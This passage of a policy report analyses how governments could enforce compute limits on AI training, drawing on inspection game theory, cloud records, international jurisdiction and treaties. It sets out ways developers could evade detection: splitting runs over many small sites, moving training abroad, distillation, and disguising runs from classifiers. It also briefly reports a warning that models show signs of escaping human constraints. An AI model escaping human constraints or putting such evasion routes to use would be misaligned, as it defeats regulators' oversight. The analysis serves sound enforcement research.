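A strict agreement would make the longest useful run more than five times longer. A developer could then use 34 sites for work that would take at least 180 at today's pace of progress. It would have fewer sites to hide, but investigators would have two years to find them instead of four and a half months. Yearly inspections would also work better, because the shorter run could start and finish between two of them. Repeated inspections are more likely to catch a problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in those controls. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over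 three.

The bound also helps to judge Seferis and Fist's aim of making violators take three years or more. At Rahman's rates for today, the three kinds of progress combine to about 14-fold a year, or nearly 3,000-fold in three years, so a model that late would be far behind. Under a strict agreement, they combine to only 4.4-fold in three years, and the model could still be among the best in the world. In either case, a late model may be dangerous even if it is uncompetitive, so whether three years is "effectively safe" depends on what governments do in that time.

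### Whether smaller runs count as success

A developer that fears exposure may still train a model, but a smaller one. In the first table, halving the site-months cuts the chance of exposure from 56% to 34%. An authority might count the smaller model as a success because it will be worse than the one the developer wanted.

How long it stays worse depends on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that let developers get the same ability from less compute. If these cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year, a developer pushed into a run ten times smaller catches up with its original plan after

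ln 10 / ln a years

With the threefold annual improvement that Rahman uses, the delay is about two years and one month. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a faster rate, about sixfold a year, which shortens the delay to 15 months. At the 50% a year that Rahman assumes under a strict agreement, the delay is nearly six years. Deterrence therefore delays the hidden developer much longer if the agreement also slows research. These figures assume that the developer learns of the new methods. If the leading companies keep them secret, catching up will take longer.

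Lawful developers already benefit greatly from runs below the thresholds. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. A rule that applied only to models above 10^26 FLOP would miss most of those models, and Anthropic did not need to hide anything to stay below it. OpenAI had made a similar choice in 2025 with GPT-5. Epoch AI explained that September that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on improving a smaller model after its main training, though Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more again.

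This weakens the case for a fixed threshold more than the case for watching compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and finding better methods takes many experiments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that better algorithms may let someone build highly capable AI in ways that are harder to monitor, while the most advanced models may still need large clusters that are fairly easy to see.

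Updating the threshold is also awkward. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare those developers, they also exempt models as capable as the ones that first worried them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of $100 million, so the amount of compute needed to trigger the bill could have risen as prices fell. That suits small companies, but an authority worried about capability needs the threshold to fall.

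Some alternatives to a large run hardly need a hidden network. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its abilities. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of such answers would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty would allow this run only if inspectors approved it. The company that runs the stronger model can prevent distillation better than anyone counting chips, because it can see which customers request unusual numbers of answers.

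Further training of an open model, one that anyone can download, is even harder to police. The treaty would ban it above 10^23 FLOP, but one unregistered site with 16 H100s could reach that in 73 days. If the risk of exposure were 0.1% a month, the site's chance of being caught in that time would be about one in 400. Removing a model's safety training takes far less compute, as Seferis and Fist note. In 2024 they were not very worried about further training of open models. They argued that if dangerous abilities needed 100 times more compute than existing models had used, starting from one of those models would save almost nothing. That argument gets weaker as open models improve, because they need less additional training to become dangerous.

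A developer could also move to a country without the rule and train at one efficient site. For a 10^25 FLOP run, the hardware would cost about $10 million instead of $31 million, with no risk of a raid. Moving would gain the developer little under European law, which applies to companies that place a model on the EU market wherever they trained it. But moving would get around a national ban on training, and stricter enforcement at home would make it more attractive.

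Pushing developers towards smaller runs is worthwhile if the main danger comes from models near the frontier and governments use the months of delay to prepare. It offers much less protection against abilities that small or freely available models already have.

### Inspections as a game

So far P has been a fixed number, but the authority chooses how often to inspect, and the developer responds to that choice. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) recounts how mathematicians have studied such contests since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. In the basic version, if the developer always complied, the authority would stop inspecting to save the cost, and the developer would then cheat. Both therefore act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options.

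Suppose that an inspection costs the authority 1 unit and an undetected violation does 16 units of harm, which an inspection always prevents. The developer gains 1 unit from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught. Under the solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the authority inspects 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of the time and the developer cheats 1/16, or about 6%, of the time. Raising the developer's loss from 4 to 9 with a heavier fine doesn't reduce cheating in this model, because the authority responds by inspecting only 10% of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection does halve the rate of cheating.

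The authority can do better still by publicly committing to inspect at random 20% of the time. If the developer believes this, it no longer gains by cheating, so it complies, and the authority's average loss falls from 1 unit to 0.2. But the commitment has to last. In von Stengel's longer game, the developer can count the inspections, so it complies while some remain and cheats as often as it likes once they run out. These results also assume that inspectors know where to go, so they apply much better to declared facilities and cloud customers than to hidden sites.

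For agreements between states, timing matters as much as frequency. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time" to the game, after which detection is too late to serve the agreement's purpose. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise calls for detection that is reliable and comes before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines these ideas in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. In the main example, each country values the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that its rival fails to answer in time at 3.2. If the rival does detect the advance in time, it resumes development and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches

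(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

That is encouragingly low, but it also means that a government that attempted a secret advance anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

The pause also requires more monitoring as it goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. The country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with its paused rival if it starts at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years later. Monitoring has to find the project within that time, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible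 from the beginning.

Based on the earlier exposure figures, a 34-site project has a 34% chance of being exposed within 12 months, which is just enough to deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause. A year later, the project would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and its 25% chance of exposure in that time would be too low to deter cheating.

Gan chose the countries' values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The threat to resume the race is also questionable. Gan bases the calibration on a scenario in which racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A government that believed this would rather tolerate its rival's cheating than restart, so its threat would not deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts more weight on limiting a cheater's head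 start. It argues that verification would probably make agreements more stable by making a large lead harder to build, which would reduce the temptation to cheat.

### Publishing detection methods

Developers can respond only to risks they know about, so a secret detector won't deter them until it catches someone. But a developer that knows how a detector works may find a way around it. Hyperdimensional argues that rules requiring cloud companies to check only customers above a compute threshold would give anyone avoiding the checks "precise instructions" on how small to make each part of a run.

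The literature on inspection games mostly favours inspectors disclosing their procedures. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models an inspector who tells the other side its procedures, and concludes that under reasonable assumptions the other side then complies. The result covers inspections that sometimes raise false alarms, as detectors of AI training runs do.

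Whether disclosure helps depends on how much it weakens the detector. A 46% chance of being stopped would deter the developer whose model is worth $100 million. If the true chance is 56% but the developer believes it is 20%, it attempts the run and has a 44% chance of finishing. If the authority publishes its methods and the chance of being stopped falls to 50%, the developer learns the odds and stays out. If the chance falls to 40%, the developer goes ahead and has a 60% chance of finishing, so the authority would have done better to keep its methods secret.

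Classifiers that recognise training could become much less effective if developers can study them, as Rahman and Tajdari found when they used a copy of their own classifier to design disguises. An authority should therefore publish its rules, how often it inspects and how well its detectors perform in independent tests, but keep the working classifier and its alarm settings secret. The thresholds in its rules have to be public in any case, since developers can't obey a limit they don't know.

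Rival states will not accept secret equipment in their data centres, so an international agreement needs methods that still work when both sides fully understand them. Random checks of recorded work qualify, as long as the operator can't predict which records inspectors will choose.

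## Conditions under which enforcement can work

Random checks of recorded work cover only chips that an authority already supervises. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any group of chips large enough to break a rule must be supervised, so the authority has to keep monitored chips compliant, bring newly made chips into monitored facilities, and find existing chips that are hidden.

### Which job fails first

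The less compute a violation needs, the more people can commit one. Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" of a policy as the threshold, in FLOP or a similar measure, at which the policy stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning depends on what the authority can do as a last resort. If it can't tell what monitored chips are doing, it can cut the power to the building. If it can't track new chips, it can halt production, because so few factories make them. Both options work however small the violation is. But the authority can't switch off a site it can't find, and small sites look like ordinary buildings. It might eventually become possible to hide smaller chip factories too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think they would still be easier to find than the sites using their chips.

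They put the limit for satellite searches at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Most rules count total FLOP, so the limit has to be converted. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP an hour. Over the longest useful run at today's pace of progress, and over the longest under a strict treaty, that comes to:

4.5 months: 1.8 × 10^22 × 3,285 hours ≈ 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP

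Two years: 1.8 × 10^22 × 17,520 hours ≈ 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP

One building that satellites might miss could therefore pass the European threshold of 10^25 in either period. It could pass the Californian threshold of 10^26 only in the longer period, but two such buildings could pass it in four and a half months. Satellites are already a weak safeguard at the current legal thresholds, even if nobody builds a network of 16-chip sites.

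The same is true of the proposed registration thresholds. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a size above which a cluster needs monitoring or a licence. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets it at 16 H100s, and the other two set it at the equivalent of roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The highest threshold is a tenth of the satellite limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right about which of the three jobs fails first, but the other two depend on the compute threshold more than they suggest. Even under the strictest power checks that Kimpson and colleagues considered, a facility with 10,000 H100s could secretly perform 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months and 10^24 in 39 days. The authority could remove the doubt by shutting the facility down, but that would also cut off every lawful customer. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles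 out of their analysis. They accept that these obstacles may matter before the technical limits do, and that stealing chips in transit gets easier when a violation needs fewer of them.

Informants are more likely to expose a run that uses more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. That is true of a single site, but not of a run that needs many. At the invented risk used earlier, a 0.1% chance of exposure per site each month, the 34-site run at 10^25 FLOP has a 56% chance of exposure over two years, and the two-site run at 10^24 FLOP has a chance of about 5%. A government that lowers its limit to gain a safety margin therefore loses much of the help it could expect from informants.

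The three jobs also affect one another. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock can't grow and shrinks as old chips fail, so the authority has to search hard only when the rule begins. Governments would gain more by tracking chips now, before any limit exists, than by waiting for better ways to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly warn against concentrating research on the search for hidden chips, because progress may be easier on the other two jobs.

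### Countermeasures against companies and states

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not measurements. The last column of the table adds the position in December 2026.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | No general registry; a US bill would require checks on exported chips |
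| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | A US bill covers export violations only |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Proposed amendment to a draft treaty |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | No agreement covers AI chips |
| Caps on connection speed | High | Low | Not adopted; Rahman advises against them |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Not adopted; Rahman advises against it |

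Nothing in the table is rated above medium against a state, and the rating for challenge inspections may still be too high. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities. Those inspections were of declared bases under the New START treaty, which allowed up to 18 a year, and they stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. An inspector looking for a hidden training site would need to enter a building the other government had never declared.

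Rahman concludes that registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make it possible to monitor hidden runs again. This is plausible for companies, because each measure makes the others more useful. For example, the memory limit makes informants more useful. But Rahman does not calculate the combined chance of detection, and governments have adopted almost none of the special measures.

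### Cloud customers

Rules are easiest to enforce against a developer that rents its chips. The provider controls the machines, so readings from them are reliable unless the provider is helping the customer cheat. The provider can also suspend the account within hours. Ansari rates the use of providers' billing and usage records as "currently deployable" and identity checks as "near-term".

Enforcement also depends heavily on how many providers the authority has to watch. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough capacity for a frontier model, even counting several sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and have cloud providers share their customer records. This approach suits the largest runs, but a run of 10^25 FLOP can use much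 smaller providers, so the authority would have to watch far more companies.

Two important conditions for enforcement are that cloud companies verify their customers and that they pool their records. As of December 2026, American cloud companies have to verify customers only in certain export cases, and no general rule requires them to pool records. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. Unless providers pooled their records, a customer could avoid these warnings by dividing a run among several of them.

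Ansari also found in April that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. The European Commission can now question a reported figure, but it first needs a reason to suspect the figure is wrong.

### Data centres abroad

A customer can also rent chips in another country. Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The United States could therefore try to enforce a rule through American companies that run data centres elsewhere.

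Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far this could reach. They collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, existing or planned, worth $360 billion in total. They then recorded where each project's operator had its headquarters:

| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
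|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of the total by value, because their projects are larger. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States:

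0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, the American government has a possible legal claim over about 76% of the world's capacity. The figure is very rough. It uses investment as a proxy for computing power and depends on the 775 projects being representative of everything outside the United States. The 54% comes from a count of "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, so it may leave out much of the capacity in smaller ones. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and information about China was especially scarce.

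The unknown operators could change the result in either direction. American companies account for about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator. But operators with something to hide may be less likely to identify themselves, and a site with 16 chips would probably never appear in such a dataset.

A government can also have a legal claim over machines without controlling them. The host country, the operator's home country and the customer's home country may all claim authority over the same machines. Richardson and colleagues expect the US government would have to negotiate with host governments, as it has over American access to data stored abroad. The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over such data. Those laws could help an investigator get records, but a government would need further legal power to order a company to stop a customer's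 training run.

Some customers could avoid both American and Chinese operators. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries including India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. An authority would need those governments to adopt similar rules and share their records.

### Private owners

When a developer owns its chips, no cloud company can suspend its account or provide independent readings. The authority needs a record of where each chip went, made before the developer hid it, and a way to check that the chip is still there. It also needs readings that the developer can't falsify, people willing to report a violation, and legal grounds to enter the sites.

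Few of these conditions hold. Most chips already in use have no confirmed address, and Rahman notes that an update can't add licensing or location checks to many of them. The gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. A registry that covered only new chips would also miss runs that combined them with older ones.

Rahman reports that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward informants. A similar programme to reward reports of unauthorised training would need a law that requires authorisation, but no changes to existing chips.

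Police can get a warrant to search a building and seize machines when they have evidence of a crime, but a large training run is not itself a crime. As of December 2026, an American investigator would have a better chance with a case about smuggled chips, fraud or false statements. A company that bought its chips lawfully might face only a penalty for failing to report, which in California is at most $1 million.

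### States

A state can withhold records, protect its staff and refuse entry to inspectors. Enforcement therefore depends on an agreement that the state has reasons to keep, and on what rivals can learn without its help.

The most optimistic assessment is Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency and that better methods will rapidly reduce the compute needed. Their conclusion therefore holds even if distributed training becomes easier, provided inspectors cover small data centres as well as large ones.

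The verification schemes Harack and colleagues have in mind rely on cooperation. They need special equipment installed in data centres and a shared facility to check the results. Harack and colleagues consider outside observation, such as satellite images, of limited use for learning what another country's computers are doing. Their schemes therefore mainly address the first of Koopmanschap and Barten's jobs, keeping known chips compliant. A state would not install the equipment at a site it never declared. Ansari adds that the tools a treaty would need most are also the least developed. These include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

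The political conditions may be harder to meet. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. No instrument could settle the right number, because it depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

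Daley thinks AI agreements could get stuck in a similar way. Inspectors who measure a country's chip use also learn how quickly it could expand a military project and where its bottlenecks are. If the government fears this and restricts access, its rival will have more doubts. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis may help inspectors find violations, but it also helps them infer secrets from the same data.

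As a partial remedy, Daley proposes testing how much each check reveals about the inspected country beyond whether it is complying, and letting that country see what inspectors keep. Cankaya's design for network taps is one attempt at this. Daley cautions that nobody has shown such protections would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China that requires each side to declare training runs above a threshold and accept monitoring of them. Both could continue to develop AI, so they would give up less than under a ban. But the country in the lead would still have little reason to join if it expected a small advantage to become permanent. Daley's agreement would also need consequences that both sides had accepted in advance, such as extra inspections or loss of market access. And it would have to find violations early,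 because discovering a run after someone has copied the model would be too late to serve as a warning.

Only one of these conditions, a small number of chip suppliers, is clearly met as of December 2026. The United States and China have no agreement that limits training, lets inspectors into data centres or sets penalties for violations.

### What governments have agreed

The most prominent American commitment is the accord that Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes a one-page document that states no consequences for companies that ignore it. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,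 summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the time, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

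These commitments concern what models do. The controls are meant, for example, to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the published dates is for counting training compute or recording chip locations. An auditor inside one of the six companies might notice an undeclared run there, but the accord doesn't cover developers that never signed it.

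In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks could eventually cover compute, but the compact is still a proposal.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. An essay published that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay suggests that officials take the danger seriously, which may make talks easier, but neither statement commits China to accepting foreign inspectors.

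None of these texts authorises anyone to interrupt a training run. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, but that happens after the developer has trained the model or while the model is being offered to customers. The American bill comes closest, since it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down powerful models, but it is not yet law.

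### The case against governing compute

In 2024, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepted training-compute thresholds as a reasonable way to get the four leading AI companies to talk to the government about safety, but he objected to using them for lasting rules that impose costs on developers. One reason was that OpenAI's o1 got some of its ability from spending more time reasoning after training, and a limit on training compute does not count that computing. Ball also predicted progress in training across many sites, because large companies, universities, open-source groups and Chinese developers would all benefit from it. Covenant-72B and Google's experiments have since supported that prediction.

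Ball's deeper objection is that governments can't control the spread of AI the way they control a product. Trying could resemble the "War on Drugs", with developers working in secret and governments knowing less than before. Ball would prefer governments to adopt AI themselves and build institutions that can cope with its effects.

Daley agrees that training compute won't remain a good measure of ability, and also cites reasoning models as an example. But Daley defends using it for now because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and produces evidence before the model is finished. Institutions that respond only to finished models would lose that early warning.

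The comparison with drugs also fits low compute limits better than high ones. Many people can produce drugs, while very few companies can make advanced chips or pay for a run near the frontier. But a hidden run at 10^24 FLOP would need only two small sites and $1.6 million in hardware. A strict ban at that level could drive some research into hiding, as Ball fears, while a rule for the largest runs would affect only a few well-known companies.

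Some early replies to the sceptics look weaker now that Covenant-72B has been trained over ordinary internet connections. The Transformer article also argued that any useful data centre would be too big to hide, and that connecting many smaller ones would require huge fibre-optic construction projects. That may still be true at the frontier, though the article warned that reinforcement learning might be easier to spread across sites.

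Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a broader objection in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), arguing that what people call AI is a continuation of ordinary computing, made up of chips, networks, data and software. On this view, a government that tried to control AI in general would end up controlling much of the digital economy.

Supporters of compute governance can answer that they want to regulate only a narrow class of equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, consider only specialised AI chips and exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. This answer holds as long as dangerous models need large numbers of specialised chips. It weakens if better methods reduce the compute required, because the strictest treaty would eventually have to lower its registration threshold far enough to cover home computers. The Pluralis-8B run already used mostly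 consumer chips, although it was far below any legal threshold. Mueller's objection is therefore strongest against a permanent ban that governments keep tightening.

The effect on privacy depends on which records the authority uses. Cloud companies can report how many chips a customer rents without reading the customer's code or messages. Monitoring everyone's internet traffic would intrude on far more people, and Rahman rates it as likely to catch very little. Rahman rates the burden on people outside the AI industry as low for registries, inspections and a memory limit, and very low for whistleblower programmes. But a pooled record of chip use could still reveal a company's plans to its competitors or a government's plans to its rivals. A law should therefore limit who can see the record, what they can use it for and how long they can keep it.

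Concentration of power is a more difficult problem, because enforcement works best when a few companies own most of the chips and a few governments supervise them. Moving small clusters into large monitored data centres would make inspections easier, but it would also make universities and start-ups more dependent on the owners of those data centres. Exemptions for small users would protect them but leave more chips unregistered. The market is already concentrated without any rules, so the danger of concentration is a stronger argument for limiting the authority's powers than for having no authority.

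The same tools could let one government decide who in other countries may use advanced computing. Richardson and colleagues point out that a country can build a data centre on its own soil and still be exposed to American law through the company that runs it. A government in that position may see an international limit on training as a way to preserve America's lead. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each chip licence, but this would not protect a country without a regulator in the group.
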